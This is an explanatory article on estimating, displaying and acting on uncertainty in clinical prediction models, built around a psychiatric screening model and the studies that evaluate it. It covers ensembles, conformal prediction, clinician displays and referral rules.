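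An ensemble's predictions allow developers to divide uncertainty into two parts. Let Y be 1 if Anna has depression and 0 if she does not, and let p be one model's probability that she has it. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. The law of total variance states:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | model)] + Var(E[Y | model])

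total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the models

The average of p(1 − p) measures data uncertainty, the doubt that would remain even if one of the models were known to be correct. The variance of p measures how much the models disagree, which serves as an estimate of model uncertainty. Suppose five models give Anna these probabilities of depression:

| Model | p | p(1 − p) | Squared distance from the mean, (p − 0.57)² |
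|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.0484 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0144 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.0009 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.0169 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0324 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.2225 | 0.0226 |

The total variance is 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.2451. Data uncertainty accounts for 0.2225 of it and disagreement between the models for 0.0226.

Disagreement between the models makes up only 9% of the total variance. Even serious disagreement is a small share when the probability is near 50%, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is then large. The square root of the disagreement variance, 0.0226, is easier to interpret: it is 0.15, so the models typically differ from their average by about 15 percentage points. Two of the five models estimated Anna's probability of depression at below 50%.

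If all five models gave 0.57, the mean and the total variance of 0.2451 would be the same, but all of the variance would be data uncertainty. In that case, the psychologist would do better to ask Anna another question. Because the models' probabilities actually range from 0.35 to 0.75, the psychologist has a reason to give any single model's answer less weight.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they are trained on the same 1,068 records, because they all have the same gaps. If those records include nobody on chemotherapy, all five models may give the man in the earlier example a 95% probability of depression. The formula would then show almost no model uncertainty and little data uncertainty, because 0.95 × 0.05 is less than 0.05.

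Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, explain why adding models may not solve this. Large neural networks often arrive at very similar solutions even when developers train them independently. The usual training procedure does not push them towards different explanations of the data, so the disagreement between their predictions can understate the real uncertainty. Ensembles also need more computation, with five models using about five times as much per prediction as one.

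### Bayesian neural networks

PrISM is a small neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. An ordinary network has one number for each weight, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution. For example, a weight might be about 0.8 but could plausibly lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

Developers start with a prior, a distribution that describes which weights they consider plausible before they use any data. It is typically a bell curve around zero. They then use Bayes' theorem to update it with the training data, and the result is called the posterior. Weights for which the data provide plenty of evidence end up with a narrow distribution, and the others keep a wide one. To make a prediction, the software averages over all possible sets of weights:

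p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here y is the diagnosis, x the patient's answers, D the training data and w a set of weights. Each set of weights gives its own prediction, and sets that are more probable under the posterior count for more.

Suppose few patients in the records gave a high answer to a question about avoiding people, so the question's weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. Suppose also that the model only decides whether someone has social phobia, and that a patient's other answers contribute −2 to the sum. If the patient answers 1 to this question, the probability of social phobia is between 18% and 29%. If the answer is 4, the probability is between 50% and 92%. The range is wider for the answer of 4, as it should be, because few patients in the records gave high answers.

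For nearly all neural networks, developers can't calculate the average exactly because there are far too many possible sets of weights. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles approximate it with a limited number of sets. Variational inference instead replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution that is as close to it as possible. To keep the calculation manageable, developers often treat every weight as independent of the others. Blattmann and colleagues warn that this understates uncertainty about patients who fall between well-separated groups. If the records contain many students and many pensioners but hardly anyone aged 45, the network's estimated uncertainty may be nearly as low for a 45-year-old as for a student.

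Blattmann and colleagues compared three methods of estimating model uncertainty on the records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer, 536 of whom died of it within 13 years of diagnosis. The methods were an ensemble, a Bayesian network with independent weights, and a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, in which uncertainty grows with a patient's distance from the training data. All three had an AUC of 0.86 and were well calibrated for patients like those in the training data. But the Gaussian process gave more reliable estimates of model uncertainty than the ensemble and the Bayesian network, whose estimates were biased.

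A clinic that compared the three on AUC and calibration alone would therefore have found no reason to prefer any of them. The result comes from one cancer dataset and a simple artificial one, so it may not carry over to psychiatry. Distance also depends only on the information given to the model. The man on chemotherapy would look unusual if his medical treatment were among the inputs, but he might look like a typical patient with depression if the model had only his questionnaire answers.

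Psychiatric researchers have tried some of these ideas. Blattmann and colleagues cite a model that combines a Bayesian network with a Gaussian process to predict illnesses, including first episodes of depression, from health records. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that attaches an uncertainty estimate to its predictions of treatment outcome after a first episode of psychosis.

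### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, converts a model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method works with any model that outputs probabilities, without retraining.

Suppose a clinic that uses a model like PrISM has records of 99 patients whom the developers did not use for training. These are the calibration cases. For each one, the software calculates a score:

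score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the true answer

If the correct diagnosis was panic disorder and the model gave it a probability of 0.70, the score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A high score means a poor prediction. The software sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and, for a target of 90%, takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that score is 0.80, the software keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.80 or less for each new patient, which means a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 0.48 for depression, 0.34 for social phobia, 0.12 for panic disorder and 0.06 for specific phobia, the set contains depression and social phobia.

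The 90% figure comes from ranking the patients' scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case her set contains the true diagnosis. This reasoning requires what statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been one of the 99.

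The argument also holds for a poor model, whose higher scores raise the cutoff and make the sets longer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting eye disease, the sets built from one model's raw probabilities contained the true answer in at most 0.2% of cases. Conformal prediction brought that rate close to the target but didn't change the faulty probabilities.

The 90% guarantee is an average over many patients, some of whose sets are more likely to be right than others. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) mistakenly applies this kind of guarantee to a single patient when it describes a 95% set with two diseases as meaning that the patient has one of them with 95% probability. In the example above, the model's own probabilities for depression and social phobia add up to 82%, yet the two diagnoses form a 90% set. Another patient's 90% set might contain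 a single diagnosis with a probability of 97%.

Like an overall accuracy figure, the guarantee can hide poor results for a minority. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 837 of 900 patients from a majority but only 63 of 100 from a minority, they still contain it for 90% of patients overall. To address this, a clinic can calculate a separate cutoff for each group or diagnosis. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) did this for Parkinson's disease and related conditions, calculating the cutoff for each diagnosis only from patients who had it. This works if each group has enough patients.

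The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a clinic might have drawn, but a real clinic usually draws one and keeps using it. The number of cases in that set therefore matters more than the guarantee implies. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of nine types of colon tissue and many different calibration sets. When each set had only 10 cases, 19% of the sets led to a coverage rate below 85%, but with 200 cases, none did.

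A clinic with 99 calibration cases has at most about a 6% chance of ending up below 85%, according to a formula they give. If the clinic wanted a separate cutoff for specific phobia and had only 24 such patients, as in PrISM's test data, the chance could be as high as about 11%.

The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ systematically from the calibration cases. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports that such differences led to poor coverage in recordings of brain activity, meaning that the sets contained the true answer less often than intended. A hospital that took its cutoff from the Danish online clinic would run the same risk. Using new calibration cases from the hospital would restore the guarantee on average but would still not protect the rare patient. If the model gives the man on chemotherapy a 95%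 probability of depression, his set contains only depression. A short set therefore doesn't show that the model's developers had data on similar patients.

The set can also repeat errors in the labels. If the Danish psychologists tended to miss social phobia in patients with low mood, sets based on their choices could miss it too and still meet the target.

Conformal prediction is still uncommon in models that use ordinary clinical data, according to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), and there seem to be few psychiatric examples. *Conformal Depression Prediction* (2024) applies it to depression severity and gives a range of scores instead of a list of diagnoses. *Conformal Learning for Quantifying Uncertainty in Psychiatric Condition Predictions* used fitness-tracker data on heart rate, steps and sleep from 13,835 people to predict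 who had an anxiety or depressive disorder. The model was right about 64% of the time, which the researchers call only marginally useful. Their prediction sets still contained the true answer 90% of the time, and they describe these sets as more reliable and actionable.

The higher figure doesn't mean that the predictions had improved, because a set that lists both possible answers, disorder and no disorder, always includes the true one. The model's top answer was wrong for about 36% of people, but the sets could miss the true answer for only 10%, so the other 26% must have had both answers in their sets. If the top answer was right at least half the time among people with both answers, such people made up at least 52% of the total, and their result was only that they might or might not have a disorder.

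## How uncertainty is shown to clinicians

The psychologist who screens Anna sees only the result of these calculations. The designer of the display decides how much of the uncertainty to show. For the same prediction, one designer might show "depression, 55%" and another might list two possible diagnoses without numbers.

### Display formats

A single percentage is quick to read and easy to compare with a threshold, but it doesn't show how much the model's results vary. A range such as 35% to 75% does, but the psychologist needs to know whether it covers all 100 PrISM runs or only the middle 90, which usually span a narrower range. A violin plot also shows where the results fall within the range. Its shape runs along the probability scale and is thickest where most of the results lie, so the psychologist can see whether they cluster around 55% or spread out towards both ends.

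Natural frequencies express a probability as a count of people, such as "of 100 patients with answers like Anna's, the clinic treated about 55 for depression". Unlike "depression, 55%", this wording makes it clear that PrISM predicts a choice of treatment. Counts may also help with rare outcomes. A clinician who reads in a suicide alert that 2 of 100 patients like this one will make an attempt within 30 days can see that 98 will not. But the counts will be wrong if the model is badly calibrated.

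Clinicians can read verbal labels such as "depression likely" without doing arithmetic, but one psychologist may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 85%. Labels also hide how much patients' probabilities differ. If the software changes from "possible" to "likely" at 60%, a patient at 61% gets the same label as one at 95% but a different label from one at 59%. Coloured risk bands have the same drawback.

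A prediction set, such as "depression or social phobia", shows which diagnoses are still in question but not which is more probable. The software can also display "no recommendation", which prevents the psychologist from relying on a weak prediction. If it doesn't give a reason, though, the psychologist can't tell whether Anna's answers fit two conditions or whether the developers had data on too few patients like her.

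### One case in three formats

PrISM's average probabilities for Anna are 55% for depression and 38% for social phobia, but the 100 runs behind these averages could vary a little or a lot. The probability of depression might stay between 50% and 60% across the runs (a stable pattern) or range from 25% to 85% (an unstable one). The table shows what the psychologist would see in each case. The prediction set includes every diagnosis with an average probability of at least 20%, as in the earlier example.

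| Format | Stable runs | Unstable runs |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Depression 55%, social phobia 38%, panic disorder 5%, specific phobia 2% | The same |
| Violin plot | Two short shapes that don't overlap: depression from 50% to 60%, social phobia from 33% to 43% | Two long shapes that overlap: depression from 25% to 85%, social phobia from 10% to 70% |
| Prediction set | Depression or social phobia | The same |

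Only the violin plot distinguishes the two patterns, so only with it can the psychologist see when the model's ranking deserves less weight.

But violin plots are easy to misread. Two short shapes that don't overlap can look like a clear result for depression, even though the model gives a 45% probability that the clinic would choose another treatment. When the shapes overlap, the plot doesn't show how often social phobia came out ahead, because it doesn't pair the results from each run. A line of text such as "depression ranked first in 70 of 100 runs" would show this directly.

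### What the Danish psychologists thought

Kelly and his co-authors showed PrISM's violin plots to five of the nine members of the clinic's screening team, in individual interviews of up to an hour. The psychologists thought aloud as they worked through four synthetic patient records. For each patient, they first judged from the record which treatment would fit, then requested the software's prediction. Below the violin plots, the screen listed the questionnaire scores and background facts that counted for and against the prediction. The psychologists could also look up individual answers.

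The interviewers defined confidence as the probability of the prediction and uncertainty as the width of the plotted shape. The psychologists often mixed up the two terms but understood the plots. One noticed that the result for social phobia lay between 20% and 40% and concluded that the model was less sure. Another looked for the thickest part of each shape but didn't know whether a given shape counted as wide. This difficulty is understandable, since the width depends partly on the dropout rate the developers chose.

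The study describes trust as developing in four stages (its abstract treats the first as background and counts three). The psychologists first wanted to try the tool, mainly to save time and make screening more consistent. They then tried to understand the model by comparing its explanations with their own reasoning. Next they considered the risks of relying on it, and finally they decided when they would use it.

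The second stage changed how some psychologists saw a case. Mark, one of the synthetic patients, avoids bridges and heights, but his questionnaire totals were low and the psychologists found him hard to assess. PrISM recommended treatment for specific phobia, mainly because he had reported having a phobia, an answer several psychologists had overlooked. In the ambiguous case of depression and social anxiety, one undecided psychologist adopted the model's prediction. That case had no single correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the psychologist relied on the model appropriately.

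All five psychologists objected that PrISM does not use what patients write in their own words. One said that the scores can suggest a clear case of depression while the text shows that the patient has applied for the wrong treatment. The psychologists were willing to let the tool send clear cases to an interview but not make a diagnosis, and they wanted a check for suicide risk before any patient went through. One found it ethically easier to accept a tool that only confirms patients and never rejects them. Another pointed out that a mistaken "yes" can also hurt patients, who may talk about painful things for an hour and then learn that the clinic can't help.

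The participants saw no figures on PrISM's accuracy or calibration, and they wanted evidence of its performance, including ongoing data once it was in use. Without that evidence, one psychologist relied on agreement instead, trusting the model more because it matched their own judgement, but then added, "But who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well."

The paper justifies its small sample with a rule from usability research that five participants reveal about 80% of the problems with an interface. That supports the findings about confusing terms and missing text. But the interviews can't show whether violin plots improve decisions, because the study had no group without them and didn't measure how often the psychologists followed wrong predictions. Four of the five psychologists already used generative AI privately, and a more sceptical team might have reacted differently to the same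 screen. None had real patients waiting, and one of the two people who analysed the interviews was Kelly, who had developed PrISM.

Because screeners have little time to study plots, Kelly and his co-authors suggest replacing the plots with a traffic light based on prediction sets. A set with one diagnosis would be green, a set with several would be amber, and an empty set or a withheld prediction would be red. The colours would depend heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 20%, no set could be empty, because the highest of four probabilities that add up to 100% is at least 25%. If a more accurate model allowed the clinic to raise the cutoff to 60% but gave Anna the same probabilities, her light would change from amber to red, because her highest probability is 55% and her set would be empty.

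### Explaining a prediction and showing its uncertainty

PrISM's screen has violin plots that show how probable each treatment is and how much the result varies, alongside lists of the answers that raised or lowered the probability. An explanation can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. For the man on chemotherapy, the software could correctly list poor sleep, little appetite and exhaustion as its reasons for predicting depression. These reasons might make the wrong prediction more persuasive, and the psychologist could not tell from them that the training data included nobody like this man.

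*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* allows a rough comparison of how explanations and displayed certainty affect clinicians' confidence. Clinicians assessed images of skin lesions first with the software's prediction alone, then with explanations and an indication of whether the software was certain. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by an average of 12.25% in the second phase, but within that phase it hardly depended on the software's certainty, averaging 7.82 when the software was certain and 7.69 when it was not. The gap was already 0.07 in the first phase, when clinicians could not see the software's certainty, though a gap that small could be due to chance. Displaying certainty may therefore have added only about 0.06 to the gap.

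The 12.25% rise in confidence can't be credited to explanations alone, because the same clinicians received explanations and certainty together. Greater confidence also doesn't mean greater accuracy. But if explanations make clinicians more confident whether or not the software is certain, they may miss the most important warning, that the software is uncertain.

A display can also show where the uncertainty comes from. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, showed cardiac critical care clinicians three sketches of uncertain predictions. One was a baseline, one used shape to emphasise areas of low uncertainty, and one used colour to emphasise areas of high uncertainty. The results suggest that the amount of uncertainty may affect trust less than how clearly the display shows its sources. The study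 was qualitative and did not measure this effect, so the idea still needs testing. In Anna's case, a designer could replace "uncertain" with "her answers fit two conditions" or "few patients in the records resemble her". The first message would give the psychologist a reason to ask more questions, and the second a reason to rely less on the model.

### Effects on decisions

Psychologists may like a display without making better decisions because of it. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested how displays affect decisions in breast cancer care. In the study, 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified 10 images without help, then 10 with each of four versions of a model that was 81% accurate. The first version gave only a diagnosis.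 The second added the probability of each diagnosis, the third marked the suspected tumour, and the fourth also distinguished areas of high and low confidence.

High confidence scores increased the clinicians' stated trust in the model but also led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses. When the scores were low, the clinicians trusted the model less, agreed with it less often and took longer to decide.

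The design allows other explanations for the results. Every clinician saw the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the images with low scores were harder to read, the clinicians might have spent longer on them even without seeing a score. The clinicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the model's suggestion, and they gave their own only if they rated their agreement below 3 on a five-point scale. The experiment therefore can't show how often clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the model's suggestion, which is the strict test of overtrust that Raees and Papangelis describe.

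Another possibility is to tell clinicians how well researchers have tested the model. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), clinicians made treatment decisions using the results of a randomised trial and a model's estimates. They tended to follow the estimates even before they learned how the developers had trained or validated the model. They adjusted their decisions in response to information about its quality, but most could not explain the quality checks they had just used. Seeing the trial results first may have influenced their later decisions. The paper recommends that regulators screen models in advance and that software show uncertainty directly, including a warning when a patient differs from those in the training data, so that clinicians don't have to appraise every model themselves.

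None of these experiments involved mental health, where a clinician often can't check a prediction against an image. *The Clinician in the Loop*, a survey of 33 mental health professionals, comes closer to Anna's situation. It examined how they responded to AI-generated multimodal data, which combines different kinds of information, such as speech and facial expression. The professionals changed their recommendations when the data pointed clearly to a different diagnosis, but nonspecific data had little effect.

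Nonspecific data gives no reason to prefer one treatment to another, so ignoring it may be sensible. But in a case like Anna's, the lack of a clear answer is itself a reason to ask more questions, which a clinician who ignores an inconclusive result may miss. The survey also found that hard-to-explain data contributed to clinical errors. The professionals saw ethical concerns, patients' trust and gaps in their own knowledge as greater barriers to using such data than practical problems. Their survey answers may differ from what they would do with a patient.

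### Simulated psychologists

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports a much larger test in mental health, with 480,000 decisions based on data from 276 clinical interviews. A program that imitated psychologists made all the decisions. It accepted each prediction of depression and PTSD severity, raised or lowered it, or deferred the decision. The researchers varied the display (a number or coloured bands), the explanations, the time available and the simulated psychologist's general attitude. In half of the conditions, overriding the prediction required an extra confirmation.

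The extra confirmation raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points because the program turns an override into an acceptance whenever the override's probability is below a set cutoff. Suppose a simulated psychologist accepts a prediction 60% of the time, raises the severity 25% of the time and lowers it 15% of the time. With a cutoff of 20%, every attempt to lower the severity becomes an acceptance, so acceptance rises from 60% to 75%. The program never turns an acceptance into an override, so acceptance can't fall. The size of the increase depends on numbers the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how psychologists would react to an extra click.

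Cenacchi and colleagues describe the extra confirmation as a guardrail that improves safety. But they measured how often the simulated psychologists accepted predictions, not whether those predictions were right. If a real confirmation step had the same effect, it would help when the psychologist was about to reject correct advice and do harm when the advice was wrong. They also report that 95% of decisions took no more than about 139 milliseconds. A person could not read the prediction in that time, so the figure doesn't show whether the step would slow down a clinic.

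The simulation provides no evidence on uncertainty displays either. The paper plots acceptance separately for numbers and coloured bands, but its published decision rule doesn't include the display format, so any difference between the two doesn't show how psychologists would respond to them. Such a simulation can still help developers find faults in their software before they recruit clinicians. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend labelling the results as simulated and adjusting the program to match the behaviour of real clinicians in a small pilot.

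Coloured risk bands can mislead clinicians when the probabilities behind them are inaccurate. In one study, researchers corrected a model's probabilities, which reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.8 to 2.8 percentage points for depression. For PTSD, the gap was still 17.1 points after the correction, and the model underestimated the risk because the data included too few people with the disorder. A gauge based on these probabilities could show a reassuring colour for someone who has PTSD.

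### Three promises about performance

A display can tell a psychologist that a prediction is uncertain, but it can't show whether the stated uncertainty has been accurate for past patients. The Danish psychologists wanted evidence of that accuracy. Kelly argues in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) that every system should come with three promises that others can check. Conversations with the clinic's staff partly inspired the proposal. The developer would supply the evidence, and the health service would verify it before deployment, then at least once a year and whenever the model or its patients change.

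| Promise | Evidence | Possible response if performance worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stated probabilities match outcomes | Accuracy and calibration for all patients | Find the cause, recalibrate or retrain |
| Scope and equity: the developer states whom the system is for, and it works for all groups among them | Accuracy and calibration for each group | Recalibrate, or exclude a group from the stated scope |
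| Shift and uncertainty: the system gives a warning when patients or data differ from those in training | Measures of uncertainty and the share of cases without a recommendation | Retrain and verify again |

In all three cases, the health service can also suspend the system. Kelly calls this arrangement a contract but doesn't mean a legal one, and it doesn't settle who is liable for harm. Each health service decides how far the system's performance can fall below its level at deployment before the decline counts as a broken promise. This allows for differences between clinics, but a service under pressure to keep the system running could allow too large a decline.

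Kelly illustrates the promises with PrISM and reports a calibration figure missing from the original paper on the model. The average gap between PrISM's probabilities and the observed outcomes was small, at 4.10 percentage points. Like PrISM's accuracy, this figure measures only agreement with the psychologists' choices, and the gap at particular probabilities can be larger than the average.

Small numbers make the second promise hard to verify. PrISM's test data included only 24 patients with specific phobia, so a separate check for men and women would leave about a dozen in each group if they were evenly split. Kelly acknowledges that some groups may be too small to analyse. The option of excluding a group also gives developers an incentive to keep the promise by declaring that the tool is not for patients it serves badly. Exclusion would protect those patients from poor predictions but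 deny them any benefit the tool might offer.

The third promise depends on which measure of uncertainty the software uses. In the PrISM example, Kelly uses negative log-likelihood:

negative log-likelihood = −ln(probability the model gave to the true answer)

For Anna, this measure is 0.60 if the psychologists choose depression and 0.97 if they choose social phobia. The software can't calculate it until they have chosen, so it can't trigger a warning while they are deciding. It can reveal a decline later, across many patients. Kelly found that the measure rose when he added errors to the data, while accuracy stayed about the same. He takes this as a sign that the model became appropriately less confident. But the measure also rises when a model gives high probabilities to wrong answers, so the increase alone doesn't prove he is right.

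Kelly's list of measures also includes predictive entropy, which the software can calculate immediately because it needs only the model's own probabilities:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all four treatments)

Entropy is zero when one treatment has a probability of 100% and reaches its maximum of 1.39 when all four have 25%. Anna's entropy is 0.92. A clinic could withhold the recommendation whenever a patient's entropy was higher than that of 95% of the patients in a validation group, so about 5% of similar patients would get no recommendation. If that share rose to 12% after the clinic began to accept hospital referrals, staff would have a reason to check whether the model still suited its patients.

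Like dropout and prediction sets, entropy can fail to flag an unusual patient. The model gives the man on chemotherapy a 95% probability of depression and divides the rest evenly among the other three possibilities, so the entropy is only 0.25.

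## Which cases the model refers to a clinician

If software withholds its recommendation for 5% of patients, someone still has to assess them. At the Danish clinic, a psychologist assesses every patient anyway. Under referral, clinicians assess only the uncertain cases, and the model's answer is final for the rest.

### From uncertainty scores to referrals

The software calculates an answer and an uncertainty score for each patient. The score could be the entropy of the probabilities, the spread of the dropout runs or the disagreement within an ensemble. The software then sorts the patients by score, and the clinic sets a referral rate, the share of cases it wants clinicians to review. With 200 patients and a rate of 20%, the 40 most uncertain cases go to a psychologist and the model answers the other 160.

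Patients usually apply one at a time, so a clinic sets its cutoff from past patients' scores, as in the entropy example. If new patients are harder to assess, more than 20% of them will exceed the cutoff, and the psychologists will have more cases than they planned for.

Which patients are referred also depends on the score the clinic uses. Suppose every model in an ensemble gave Anna a 55% probability of depression and a 38% probability of social phobia. The entropy of her prediction would be high, so a clinic that used entropy would probably refer her, but one that used disagreement would not, because the models agree.

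Researchers also call this approach abstention or selective prediction. A model that leaves more of its uncertain cases unanswered should make fewer errors on the rest, but it creates more work for others. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to a 1970 paper by Chow.

### When a review is worth its cost

A clinic can choose its cutoff by comparing the expected cost of the model's answer with that of a review. The costs can be in any unit, such as hours of work or an agreed measure of harm. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20, a review costs 3, and clinicians are wrong in 10% of the cases they review. If p is the chance that the model is wrong, then:

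expected cost of the model's answer = 20 × p

expected cost of a review = 3 + 0.10 × 20 = 5

The review is cheaper when 20 × p is more than 5, so the clinic should refer every case in which the model's chance of error exceeds 25%. In general, it should refer a case when:

p > clinician's error rate + (cost of a review / cost of a wrong answer)

PrISM's confidence that Anna has depression is 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of error. Its answer has an expected cost of 9 and a review costs 5, so on these figures she should see a psychologist. But the review cost assumes that psychologists are wrong 10% of the time, which is an average over all patients, and Anna's case is hard. If they are wrong about 30% of patients like her, a review costs 3 + 6, also 9, and the clinic gains nothing by referring her. Above 30%, referring her has a higher expected cost than accepting PrISM's answer.

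The rule also treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose that missing a patient in danger counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 5 and a review still as 3. For a patient with a 4% risk, the expected loss is 4 if the model answers "not in danger" and 4.8 if it answers "in danger". If clinicians miss 10% of patients in danger and raise no false alarms, referring the patient for review has an expected loss of 3.4. The clinic should therefore refer this patient, even though the answer "not in danger" has only a 4% chance of being wrong.

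A cutoff based on uncertainty alone would miss such a patient. *R-GCRED*, a proposed framework for depression screening, combines the two approaches. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the software withholds its answer and requests more data. Otherwise it chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss, counting a missed case as worse than an unnecessary screening.

The cost rule needs accurate probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* points out that a rule based on a model's confidence inherits any miscalibration in the model. If the model gives a 15% chance of error but the true chance is 30%, it will answer a case that a clinician should have reviewed.

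For a patient like Anna, asking another question may take less effort than a full review. *DoC* (2026) uses "defer" to mean waiting for more information. Its model receives the conversation between a clinician and a patient as it unfolds, and at each point it either commits to a diagnosis or waits. Waiting can reduce data uncertainty, but not necessarily model uncertainty.

### Models trained to defer

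A clinic can add the cost rule to a model that is already trained. In learning to defer, developers instead train a model to decide which cases to hand over to a clinician. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that these methods usually model the human expert's performance explicitly. According to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), ordinary abstention is the special case of learning to defer with one expert and a constant cost.

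Suppose the model has a 40% chance of error for each of two patients. Clinicians usually misjudge 10% of patients like the first and 50% of patients like the second. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would treat them alike. With the costs above, the model's answer costs 8 for either patient, while a review costs 5 for the first and 13 for the second. A model that has learned where clinicians make mistakes would refer only the first patient.

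*Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* (Popat and Ive, 2023) describes one way to train such a model. Developers add "refer" as a third possible answer beside "depression" and "no depression", and penalise the model by a set amount for each referral. Popat and Ive used uncertainty scores instead, because developers can then keep their existing model and clinics can easily change the referral rate.

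Learning where clinicians make mistakes requires their decisions on many cases and a separate record of the right answers. PrISM's data has no separate record, because the psychologists' choices served as the right answers. Staff also change, and the same person may make more mistakes at the end of a long day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts who change over time and cites work on deferral that accounts for fatigue.

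### A test on mental health text

Popat and Ive borrowed uncertainty-based referral from medical imaging, where researchers had used it for diabetic eye disease and skin cancer. They knew of no earlier study that compared uncertainty-aware models for mental health text as thoroughly as theirs.

The researchers used two sets of texts. The first consisted of 474 transcripts in which 256 people described a picture of a busy household scene, a standard test of language. The model had to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The second consisted of 813 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, and the model had to detect whether the patient had depression. On average, three teams had independently labelled each summary, and they disagreed on about 10% of the summaries.

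Popat and Ive built seven uncertainty-aware models, using dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks. On the dementia transcripts, their accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 82.9%. In three of the ensembles, the individual networks disagreed on more than 40% of cases, although they differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The models were usually more uncertain when they were wrong. Popat and Ive raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points on the remaining transcripts by referring the most uncertain 10%. The best model passed 88.1%, the highest accuracy they cite from earlier work, after referring about 15% of cases.

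If the 3-point gain applies to that model, we can roughly estimate how many of the referred cases it would have got wrong. Out of 100 transcripts, the model would be wrong about 17. To raise accuracy on the remaining 90 from 83% to 86%, the 10 it referred must have included about 4 of those errors, whereas random referral would have included 1 or 2. The model would have been right about the other 6, so clinicians would have to get more than 6 of the 10 right for referral to improve overall accuracy.

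Popat and Ive assumed that the human was always right and scored the model only on the cases it kept. Their result shows that the model's uncertainty helps to locate its errors, but not whether a clinician and a model do better together.

The second analysis used the discharge summaries to simulate a fallible human. When the teams disagreed, the majority label counted as the truth and the simulated human gave the minority label. The human was therefore wrong about roughly 10% of cases, much like the model. Referring the most uncertain cases still raised the model's accuracy on the cases it kept, but the combined accuracy of the model and the human did not clearly improve.

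Popat and Ive then tried another rule:

referral score = model uncertainty − human disagreement

Human disagreement is the share of labels that differ from the most common one. If two teams answer "no depression" and one answers "depression", the disagreement is 1/3. If the model's uncertainty is 0.40, subtracting this disagreement gives a referral score of about 0.07. The cost rule follows the same logic, subtracting the clinician's chance of error from the model's.

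With this rule, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose by up to 5.5% at referral rates of up to 20%. Popat and Ive compare this with a gain of 3% for the first rule. But the 5.5% includes the simulated human's answers, while the 3% comes from a graph of the model's results on only the cases it kept. When the human's answers were included, the graph for the first rule was roughly flat.

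A like-for-like comparison would therefore favour the second rule even more, but the simulation was bound to favour it, because the simulated human was wrong exactly where the labels disagreed and the rule used those same disagreements to decide which cases not to refer. A clinic has no such information about a new patient, because she has not already been assessed by three teams. Popat and Ive considered training a model to predict disagreement, but they had only 73 examples and concluded that its estimates would not be reliable.

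They also raise the objection that their own rule leaves the model to answer the cases that divide experts. The model may be certain about such a case only because it uses a simpler method than the experts do. They suggest that a clinic could add the two uncertainties instead of subtracting one from the other. The table shows how much difference this would make for four invented patients.

| Patient | Model uncertainty | Human disagreement | Score if subtracted | Score if added |
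|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the clinic has time for two reviews, subtraction selects A and D, while addition selects B and C. Subtraction ranks D above the two patients on whom the experts disagree, even though D is an easy case for both the model and the experts.

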